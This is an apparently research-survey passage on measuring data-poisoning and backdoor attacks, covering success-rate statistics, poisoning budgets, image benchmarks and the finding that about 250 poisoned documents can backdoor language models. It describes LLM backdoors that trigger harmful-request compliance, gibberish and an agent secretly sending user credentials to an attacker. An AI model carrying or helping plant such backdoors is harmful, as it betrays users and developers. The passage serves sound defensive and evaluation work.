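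The attack looks stronger if we compare the poisoned Mistral model's rates with and without the trigger, which differ by 32 points. Most of that gap arose because the model became more likely to refuse when the trigger was absent. The fine-tuning data probably caused this, since Li and colleagues describe mixing the poisons with harmful requests that had no trigger and were paired with safe responses. The comparison with the unpoisoned model measures what the attacker gained, and the comparison with and without the trigger measures how much the trigger controls the poisoned model. Both are useful, so a paper should report all four rates.

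Tests of defences also need a correct attack success rate (ASR) for the undefended model. Li and colleagues' table of jailbreak defences for Llama-2-7B gives an average undefended ASR of 96.1%, but this looks like a copying error. The five rates behind that average are identical to the sentiment misclassification rates in another table, and the jailbreak rates in that other table average 84.2%. Fine-tuning on clean data left an ASR of 83.8%, so it probably had almost no effect, although it appears to have lowered the ASR by 12 points.

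### How much of the result could be chance

A success rate from a limited number of trials is only an estimate. Its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the observed success rate and N is the number of independent trials. If an attack succeeds in 92 of 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Someone who repeated the whole experiment many times would typically get results about that far from the true rate.

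Schwarzschild and colleagues report this result, for feature collision, as 92.00 ± 2.71 and call the range a confidence interval. The 2.71 is one standard error, and a range of one standard error either side contains the true rate only about 68% of the time. Readers often assume that a confidence interval is a 95% interval, which would need about 1.96 standard errors either side, or roughly 87% to 97% here.

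The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Convex polytope's 88% has a standard error of 3.2 points. The 4-point gap between the two attacks therefore has a standard error of 4.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The same check matters for the benchmark's ranking of all six attacks, because several scores are close.

Mistral's 7-point rise also falls short of the usual 95% confidence threshold. Li and colleagues describe a test set of 120 prompts, which gives the rise a standard error of 4.4 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the rise is only about 1.5 standard errors. The printed percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 120, so the actual number of prompts may have been different. Llama's 75-point rise is far too large to be due to chance.

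Many early papers ran too few trials to tell similar attacks apart. The feature collision and convex polytope papers used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and the hidden-trigger paper reported ten for its random class pairs on CIFAR-10. With ten trials and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is 14 percentage points. Halving that error requires four times as many trials. Each trial means training a classifier again, which is why Schwarzschild and colleagues settled on 100.

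The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. An attack that fails in all 100 trials gets a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were known exactly. When there are fewer than five successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues substitute p = 1/2, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 trials. This is cautious, but it produces results such as 1 ± 5%, a range that includes negative success rates. A checklist for authors reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against error bars that extend into impossible values.

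When an attack fails in every trial, a direct calculation is more informative. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero successes in 100 trials is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 3%.

### Choosing the trials

A large N does not account for variation between models if every trial uses the same one. Testing 9,000 triggered images on one backdoored model gives a tiny standard error, but training again from a different random start can change the ASR by more than that. Dey and Islam cleaned a poisoned dataset with their own defence and trained three models on the result. The dog-to-cat ASR averaged 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between models. The formula above would give only 1.4 points for their 1,000 test images. Three models are too few to estimate the spread well, but Abad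 and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran each defence ten times against BadNets. ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was mostly stable.

The attack can also vary between runs. Wu and colleagues note that testers usually pick the images to poison at random, and that ASR often changes a lot when the attack is repeated. They found that the choice of images mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%.

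Tests also need to vary the target. In the Maryland benchmark's re-created tests, each trial draws one of ten trained models at random, then a target image, a base class and the base images. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of these trials, but in only 80% when Schwarzschild and colleagues used the original paper's airplane and frog classes throughout. The fixed pair was harder than average, so there is no sign that the original researchers had picked an easy one, but it was still a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds in general.

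If a tester samples ten answers from a language model to each of 100 prompts, the 1,000 answers aren't 1,000 independent trials, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package that implements the formulas, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those calculated as if every answer were independent.

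Testers can get more out of the same number of trials by pairing them. The Maryland benchmark uses a fixed seed, a number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable, so that every attack faces the same targets and base images. Suppose attack A succeeds in 60 of 100 trials and attack B in 50. Treated as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose that both attacks faced the same 100 targets, that A alone succeeded on 14 of them and that B alone succeeded on 4. The standard error of the paired difference is

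√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 100) / 100 = 0.041

or 4.1 points, and the difference is now about 2.4 standard errors. The targets on which both attacks succeeded or both failed no longer add noise. Other researchers can do this calculation only if the authors publish the result of each trial, so a table of averages isn't enough.

Averages can also hide failures. In the Maryland benchmark's trials with training from scratch on CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time, but that is the average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. An attacker who knows that the victim uses a ResNet has a much better attack than the average suggests.

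For a defence, the worst case usually matters more than the average, because the attacker picks the attack. Dey and Islam's defence left an ASR of 0.2% for trucks and deer and about 24% for each of three other class pairs. A test on trucks and deer alone would have suggested that it removed the attack completely. The average of 18% isn't much better as a summary, since it describes none of the four pairs. (Abad and colleagues propose a score called MADS for how much a defence's ASR varies between datasets.)

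### When the attacker gets several tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and the attacker's answer the next time. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single answer works 81% of the time if the tester counts any success among 32 answers, as at least one comparison of poisoned language models does. The same rule inflates the rate for an unpoisoned model, from 1% on a single answer to 28% with 32. A tester who uses it for the poisoned model therefore has to use it for the unpoisoned one too.

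When p differs between prompts, the tester should apply this formula to each prompt and then average the results, because putting the average p into the formula overstates the overall rate. Suppose that half the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average p is again 5%, for which the formula gives 81%. But the chance of a success within 32 answers is 97% for the first half and zero for the second, so the overall rate is 48%.

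The single-answer rate is appropriate for an ordinary user who asks once, and the any-of-k rate for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. A paper has to report k and should preferably report both rates.

### False alarms, running time and clean models

A defence that filters training data will also remove some clean examples. Dey and Islam tested filters on an attack that wrongly labels 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. SPECTRE, a filter that looks for unusual examples in the poisoned model's internal representations, had to delete 10,000 images, 8,555 of them clean, to catch at least 90% of the poisons in the truck-to-deer attack. Dey and Islam's own method deleted 1,419, of which 69 were clean. SPECTRE's ASR after retraining was 1.0%, slightly better than the published 1.7%, which suggests that Dey and Islam did not put it at a disadvantage, as can happen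 when researchers compare a rival method with their own.

Filters that run while the model is in use raise false alarms even when no one is attacking. If the sign classifier reads a million signs a day, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly rejects 10,000 of them.

Papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen poison as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a safer model, so the reliable way to test a filter is to train a model on the data it leaves. On the dog-to-cat attack, a method called Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.959, against 0.951 for Dey and Islam's method. But when each deleted the same number of images, the model trained on the rest had an ASR of 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with Dey and Islam's method. AUROC reflects the whole ranking, but a filter deletes only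 the examples ranked most suspicious, and Confident Learning had put fewer poisons among them.

A defence is unusable if it takes too long to run, yet only about 5% of the papers in Abad and colleagues' review reported running time. In their tests, several defences failed to finish within ten hours. They recommend comparing each defence's running time with that of ordinary training or use of the model on the same hardware.

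Finally, a company that applies a defence usually doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, so testers should also run the defence on a clean model. Most of the papers in the review didn't discuss this case. When Abad and colleagues ran defences on CIFAR-100 models trained on unpoisoned data, clean accuracy averaged 82% with BadExpert, 40% with I-BAU and 13% with Metasift. BadExpert did the least harm, but it left an ASR of 88% when 5% of the data was poisoned.

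## Setting how much the attacker may change

An attack's success rate depends on how much the tester lets the attacker change. In tests on images, the tester needs to set three limits: how many training examples the attacker may poison, how far each one may differ from the original (the perturbation bound ε), and how large the trigger may be.

The tester has to set these limits together, because an attacker can trade one for another. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies this tradeoff in a simplified two-class model. When the attacker poisons only a small share π of the data, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows in proportion to π^(−γ). If γ were 1/2, for example, an attacker who poisoned a quarter as much data would need a trigger twice as strong. An attack that seems to need very few poisoned examples may therefore just have a more visible trigger.

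### The same percentage of different datasets

Papers on image attacks usually give the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, but a rate of 1% can mean 5 poisons in 500 images or 500 in 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether that matters. They took their re-created versions of four original tests and varied the size of the training set, with 1% of it poisoned throughout. These are the success rates, in per cent:

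| Poisons / images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 10 / 1,000 | 47 | 100 | 4 | 35 |
| 25 / 2,500 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 400 / 40,000 | 80 | 43 | 68 | 62 |
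| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Convex polytope is the best attack in the top row and the worst in the bottom row, and the clean-label backdoor is the reverse. These changes are too large to be explained by chance, since most of the figures have standard errors of 4 to 7 points. Two papers could both report "1% poisoned" and reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger.

The clean-label backdoor's jump probably occurs because its victim trains from scratch and has to learn the patch from the poisons, and a few dozen patched images are too few for that. Convex polytope's decline is harder to explain. A larger dataset may contain more correctly labelled images that resemble the target, and these could pull the classifier back towards the right answer.

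The four columns come from four different setups, so the researchers repeated the experiment in the benchmark's common transfer-learning test, where the victim uses a frozen ResNet-18 feature extractor pre-trained on a different dataset (CIFAR-100) and ε is 8/255. The attacks show no steady trend. Feature collision moves up and down between 2% and 23%. Convex polytope rises from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then drops to 4% with 500. Neither backdoor exceeds 10%, and the clean-label backdoor no longer climbs, as one would expect if a frozen extractor barely responds to the patch.

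The benchmark's standard size is 25 poisons in 2,500 images. In the repeat, three of the attacks did best at that size and feature collision scored one point below its best. For the two backdoors, though, the differences are within the noise. The standard scores are therefore about as high as these attacks get at a 1% rate in this test.

### More poisons in the same dataset

In the experiments above, the number of poisons grew with the number of clean images. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they kept the dataset at 2,500 images and added poisons. The table compares the white-box results from that experiment with those from the 1% experiment. Each row has the same number of poisons but different amounts of clean data.

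| Poisons | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Feature collision, 1% poisoned | Convex polytope, 2,500 images | Convex polytope, 1% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 22% | 22% | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 23% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 59% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| 250 | 93% | 14% | 49% | 2% |

With 2,500 images, the ranking depends on the budget. Convex polytope leads by 33% to 22% at 25 poisons, and feature collision leads by 93% to 49% at 250. The gap at 25 poisons is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it might be chance, but the gap at 250 is nearly 8. (Another table in the same paper gives 24% and 16% for the test with 25 poisons, which doesn't change the order.)

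The formulas may explain this. Each feature-collision poison adds an example with the attacker's label right next to the target, so the effect should add up. Convex polytope needs the poisons to surround the target, and once they do, adding more may not help much. The lead also changes when the attacker makes poisons on several networks at once and the victim uses a network the attacker hasn't seen. Convex polytope is then slightly ahead at 50 poisons (22% against 20%) but far behind at 250 (37% against 69%).

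Adding more poisons did not make the backdoor attacks in this test more successful. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 5% to 1%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor's varied between 2% and 10% with no upward trend. A tester who tried only these two attacks might conclude that the budget hardly matters.

The table also shows that the number of poisons alone isn't enough to measure these attacks. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeds 93% of the time in a dataset of 2,500 images but 14% of the time in one of 25,000. A paper on image attacks therefore needs to give both the number of poisons and the size of the dataset.

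### How far each poison may differ from the original

The original tests used very different pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created each one with ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel change by about 3% of its range. This limit is common in research on attacks that alter images at test time.

| | Limit in the re-created test | Success | Success at ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | none | 92% | 7% |
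| Convex polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 | 69% | 59% |

Feature collision falls from first place to last, while convex polytope loses only 8 points. The hidden-trigger row is hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the re-created test already used 8/255 and should show no change, but the main text gives 16/255. A 10-point fall is about 1.5 standard errors here, so it could be chance whichever value is correct.

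Some of the supposedly clean-label poisons were badly distorted. One feature-collision poison, made from a picture of a cat, was unrecognisable, and a convex-polytope poison made from an airplane was covered in noise. Feature collision's original objective sets no maximum change, so the search can distort an image heavily if that brings the poison close enough to the target. The re-created test also starts by blending the target into each base image at 30% opacity. Where the two pictures differ by 100 brightness levels, that step alone changes a pixel by 30, almost four times what ε = 8/255 allows. Convex polytope had a maximum of 25.5/255, which lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of its range.

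This undermines the clean-label claim, since nobody checking an unrecognisable picture could confirm that it shows a cat.

A tight ε may weaken the clean-label backdoor for an additional reason. The benchmark applies the limit to the finished poison, including the patch, so a smaller ε makes the base image easier to recognise and also makes the trigger fainter in the training data.

A pixel limit ε is only a rough measure of what people notice. WaNet's warp can change pixels a lot along the edges of objects and still look natural, so it would fail a strict limit that an ugly but faint noise pattern would pass. Schwarzschild and colleagues also accept that avoiding automated detection may matter more to an attacker than fooling a person. But for attacks that all add small changes to pixels, a shared ε is easy to enforce and much better than no limit.

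### The size and pattern of the trigger

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The original hidden-trigger attack used an 8×8 patch, which covers about 6% of the image, and the clean-label backdoor used a 3×3 patch, which covers under 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried both attacks with three patch sizes:

| | 3×3 | 5×5 | 8×8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% |
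| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 97% | 100% |

The clean-label backdoor leads the hidden-trigger attack by 86% to 69% with the original patch sizes, and by 86% to 20% when both use 3×3 patches. Much of the hidden-trigger attack's apparent strength came from its larger patch, although the comparison is still imperfect because the victim models in the two re-created tests train differently.

The pattern on the patch matters too. When the researchers gave the clean-label backdoor the other attack's patch, shrunk to 3×3, its success fell from 86% to 2%. The hidden-trigger backdoor reached 51% with the clean-label patch enlarged to 8×8. The paper prints this as a drop of 8 points, but compared with the 69% in the re-created test it is a drop of 18. (A drop of 8 would fit the 59% measured at ε = 8/255, so the researchers may have used that figure as the baseline.)

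The benchmark's rules fix the patch at 5×5 pixels and let the attacker choose the pattern. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out how well an attack can perform, but researchers then have to publish the patch they used. Otherwise another team could follow the same method with a different pattern and find that the attack almost never succeeds.

### How many images an attacker could plausibly poison

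A budget can be fair but still unrealistic. To see how much of a scraped dataset one party might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), with an average of about 8 across the ten classes.

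A clean-label attacker who can poison only one class might therefore control 5% to 14% of it. In a dataset with ten equal classes, that is about 0.5% to 1.4% of the images. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 10% of one class is 0.01% of the dataset, far below the rates that poisoning papers usually test. Dirty-label attackers can poison more of the dataset, because they can take images from any class and relabel them.

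By this standard, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 budgets are generous but plausible. The 25 poisons used for transfer learning and the 500 used for training from scratch each make up 10% of the base class. In the TinyImageNet tests, the attacker can poison 250 of the 500 images in a class. The budget at which feature collision reached 93% is more extreme still, because the attacker would control all 250 of the class's images in the fine-tuning set.

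The Google count is only a rough guide because it covers ten common words and about the first page of results. A large source is also likely to be an established website that the attacker doesn't own, and a determined attacker could spread poisons over many small sites instead.

### A near-constant number for language models

Earlier research on poisoning the pre-training of language models also set budgets as percentages, typically around 0.1% of the text. This raises the question of whether a larger model, which trains on more clean text, needs proportionally more poison.

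Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

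The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poison contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted the backdoor as working if the rise exceeded 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The required percentage therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 between these two models, while the required number of documents stayed the same.

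"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment doesn't locate the threshold precisely. One model might need 110 poisoned documents and another 240, and both would fail with 100 and succeed with 250. That range is still small compared with the twentyfold difference in clean data. The backdoors also appeared after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500 of them.

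Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples, although packing many of them into each training step made them somewhat less efficient.

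They also tested fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% after 50 to 90 poisons, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, they fitted this formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisons. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

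The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only when the training settings are fixed.

### Replications and objections

Other researchers have since found thresholds in fine-tuning, but at very different numbers of poisoned examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests became effective at about 50, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

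Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a harder behaviour in *SilentCall*, in which an agent secretly sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with 750 or fewer poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Its success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned data. However, they varied the clean data only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

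The percentage did affect whether the agent's backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisons didn't outnumber the clean examples, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

The main objection to the 250-document result is that gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, and notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The objection has some experimental support. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 250 documents produced no working backdoor in command-line agents, which were trained further on clean data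 after pre-training.

The gibberish experiment also stopped at the end of pre-training, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero for Pythia. An attacker may therefore need more poisons, or better ones, to affect the finished assistant.

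The result doesn't carry over to every kind of poisoning either. Feature collision became much weaker when the same 250 poisons were mixed with more clean images. The difference is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on more of it does little to undo the backdoor. In a triggerless image attack, correctly labelled images that look like the target counteract the poisons, and a larger dataset has more of them. A percentage may still be the natural measure for attacks meant to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the loss of language quality to the share of poisoned text.

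### Why a constant count makes percentages misleading

If a tester lets the attacker poison 0.1% of the pre-training text at every model size, the attacker gets about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one, assuming documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used. Both budgets are far above the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, so the test can't show how many the attack needs. If the larger model then looks more vulnerable, that may be because it was trained on 22 times as many poisoned documents.

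The opposite mistake is to apply the 0.00016% that worked on the largest model to the smallest one. That would be about 11 documents, and the attack would almost certainly fail. A developer who adds clean data to lower the percentage gains little protection against this kind of backdoor.

A document count has to specify whether it means documents the attacker posts or documents that reach the final dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into the final dataset would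 take roughly 190,000 attempts. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting, but it takes much more effort than posting 250 documents.

Graf and colleagues nevertheless set the budgets for their own training runs as percentages of tokens. At 0.001%, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, was trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and their largest, with 1.3 billion, on about 520,000. The amount of poison therefore varies along with model size in their comparison.

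### What to report

A paper should give the number of poisons, the total number of training examples and the resulting poisoning rate, which can affect how well defences work and whether a backdoor stays hidden. Text papers should also give the number of poisoned tokens, because documents vary in length. For clean-label attacks, it helps to add the poisoned share of the base class, which shows more directly what the attacker must control. Image tests also need ε and the size and pattern of the trigger. For example, a paper could report "Feature collision, 100 poisons in 2,500 images (4% of the data, 40% of the base class), ε = 8/255" instead of only "4% poisoned".

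Reporting results at several budgets is better than reporting them at one. At 50 poisons, feature collision and convex polytope are nearly tied, and only results at larger budgets show that one of them keeps improving. Varying the number of poisons at a fixed dataset size, and then the dataset size at a fixed number of poisons, also separates two effects that the 1% experiment combined. The same approach works for ε. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a defence using the Maryland benchmark's triggerless attacks, reports results at 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255.

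Measuring the curve takes a lot of computing because every point needs its own trials. *SAGE* uses 20 trials per result, which gives a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, too large to distinguish attacks with similar success rates. A tester with limited computing can start with a few trials at widely spaced budgets, such as 25, 100 and 400 poisons, and then run most of the remaining trials in the range where the success rate changes fastest.

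## Setting how the victim trains, and how the ranking of attacks changes

Two tests with the same attacker budget can produce very different results because their victims train differently. The tester has to choose the victim's network, optimiser, augmentation and pre-training data, and decide how much of this the attacker knows. To find out how much these choices matter, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created four attacks near their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. The starting success rates were 92% for feature collision, 88% for convex polytope and 86% for the clean-label backdoor. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the paper gives a starting rate of 69%, but two of the drops listed in its appendix start from 59%.

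### One change at a time

These are the results for the two triggerless attacks:

| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Victim trains with SGD and augmentation | 51% | 19% or 12% |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (it already did) |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning data don't overlap | 16% | 100% |
| Attacker doesn't know the victim's network | 4% | 16% |
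| Target image is flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |
| Only the original paper's pair of classes | 80% | 83% |

The drops for feature collision and convex polytope with SGD and augmentation probably have different causes. Feature collision needs a victim that fits even its oddest training examples. The AlexNet variant in this test classified 99.99% of its training images correctly without augmentation but only about 90% with it, so augmentation made it more likely to leave a poison unfitted. Convex polytope's victim, a ResNet-18, still fitted 99.99% of its training images with augmentation, so unfitted poisons can't explain that drop. But random crops and flips change the poisons' features, so the poisons may no longer surround the target. Augmentation also raised the ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%, and the attacker probably has to move each poison further when the network separates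 the classes better.

The same paper gives both figures for convex polytope, 19.09% in the text and 12% in the appendix. A rate of 19.09% is impossible with 100 trials but matches 21 successes in 110 trials, so the figures may come from different runs. They are about 1.4 standard errors apart, and both are a large drop from 88%.

Feature collision almost stops working when the victim is a ResNet-18. In this test the victim fine-tunes all its layers, and Shafahi and colleagues had found that the early layers can then learn to distinguish a poison from the target. A ResNet-18 may be better at this than the older network. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate also fell, from 59% or 69% to 18%. Its victim retrains only the last layer, so a more likely cause there is that the ResNet-18 separates the classes better, since it was about 10 points more accurate than the network it replaced.

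Schwarzschild and colleagues removed the data overlap in the original transfer-learning tests by pre-training on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and concluded that proper transfer learning is less vulnerable. But this test also used a ResNet-18 for every attack, which may explain the lower success rates. Feature collision succeeded 16% of the time, far below 92% but above the 4% it got against a ResNet-18 with overlapping data. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 18% for the ResNet-18 alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

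Convex polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100%, and it gives the cleanest comparison because its victim was a ResNet-18 throughout. An extractor trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to group each of the ten classes tightly. One trained on CIFAR-100 was not trained to separate those classes, so their images probably lie closer together and the poisons have less distance to cover. Surrounding the target should also work best under the conditions used here, where the attacker knew the extractor exactly, the extractor stayed frozen, and each pixel could change by up to 25.5/255.

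Attacks that depend on the feature extractor do badly when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. Poisons for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor were made on AlexNet variants and tested on a ResNet-18. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded only 2% of the time, against 18% when the attacker knew the victim used a ResNet-18. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time in both cases. Convex polytope kept a little more of its success when moved from a ResNet-18 to a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The clean-label backdoor stayed at 86% because its original test already assumed the attacker didn't know the victim's network.

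Flipping the target imitates an attacker who has one photograph of an object while the victim's system sees another. Feature collision places its poisons close to the features of one exact picture, and the mirror image has different features. Convex polytope does better, probably because the target's features can shift somewhat and still be surrounded by the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues present the flip as a generous test, since real photographs of the same object vary more. The flip may be harder than they suggest, because these victims trained without flips, which would have encouraged them to treat mirror images alike. An attacker can also prepare for variation by making the poisons from several photographs of the object. When Aghakhani and colleagues did this with Bullseye Polytope, the attack worked on about 50% of unseen photographs of the object, over 16 percentage points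 more than with a single photograph.

The choice of classes had the smallest effect. Convex polytope's 5-point drop could be due to chance, while feature collision's 12-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors.

### Augmentation does much less against availability poisoning

Cropping and flipping training images hardly protects a victim whose whole dataset is poisoned. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared nine availability attacks on victims that learn from labelled images. The "attacker" here is often someone who wants to stop companies from training on their photographs, and so alters every picture before posting it. Attacks are scored by the victim's accuracy on clean test images, so a lower score means a stronger attack, unlike with attack success rate.

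The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, for five of the nine attacks. The model reaches 94% when trained without poisoning. MixUp blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image onto another.

| Attack | Crops and flips | MixUp | CutMix | Greyscale | JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising noise | 21% | 31% | 22% | 92% | 81% |
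| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 6% | 15% | 14% | 11% | 84% |
| Autoregressive noise | 12% | 14% | 13% | 35% | 85% |
| One Pixel Shortcut | 15% | 49% | 65% | 20% | 78% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 70% | 74% | 67% | 63% | 85% |

Most of these attacks add a faint pattern that predicts the label more easily than the object does, so the network learns the pattern instead of the object. The pattern survives cropping and mirroring, and it appears in every training image, so the network has many examples to learn it from. Feature collision relies on the exact features of a few poisons, so small changes to those images weaken it more.

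JPEG compression works better because it discards fine detail, which includes much of the pattern. It brought accuracy to between 69% and 85% for all nine attacks. Greyscale removes patterns that depend on colour, which is apparently why it works well against error-minimising noise and badly against some other attacks. Qin and colleagues conclude that conventional augmentation is ineffective against all the attacks, but their results for One Pixel Shortcut contradict this. That attack changes a single pixel, which CutMix will sometimes paste over. Stronger augmentation can help more generally. One method applies several heavy augmentations to each image and trains on the version that is hardest for the network to classify. It restored accuracy to between 78% and 94%.

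Compression was less effective on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a clean model reaches 72%, JPEG brought accuracy back to only 32% to 41% for the three attacks tested. The victim's architecture made little difference to the undefended attacks. Qin and colleagues tried four attacks on four other architectures, and clean accuracy stayed between 12% and 21%. Two of those attacks had used a ResNet-18 to make the poisons, and the other two had used no network at all. (The main text gives 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, for CIFAR-10, while the table of default settings gives 50, so anyone repeating the tests should check the code.)

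Availability attacks have a different weakness because they usually need to poison nearly all the training data. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), leaving 5% of CIFAR-10 clean brought accuracy back to 76–84%, and leaving 20% clean brought it back to 88–91%. Later attacks may be harder to weaken with clean data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes one that remains effective when 20% of the data is clean, and against MixUp, CutMix and adversarial training (training the network on deliberately altered images).

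### The Maryland benchmark's rules

Changing one condition at a time shows how fragile each attack is, but it doesn't rank the attacks, because each one started from a different test. For a ranking, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed all the conditions together. The CIFAR-10 tests work like this:

| | Transfer learning | Training from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | frozen extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | random weights |
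| Training images | 2,500 (250 per class) | 50,000 |
| Poisons | 25 | 500 |
| Epochs | 40 | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, then 0.001 after epoch 30 | 0.1, divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 150 |
| Victims | white-box: the attacker's ResNet-18; black-box: VGG11 and MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2 |

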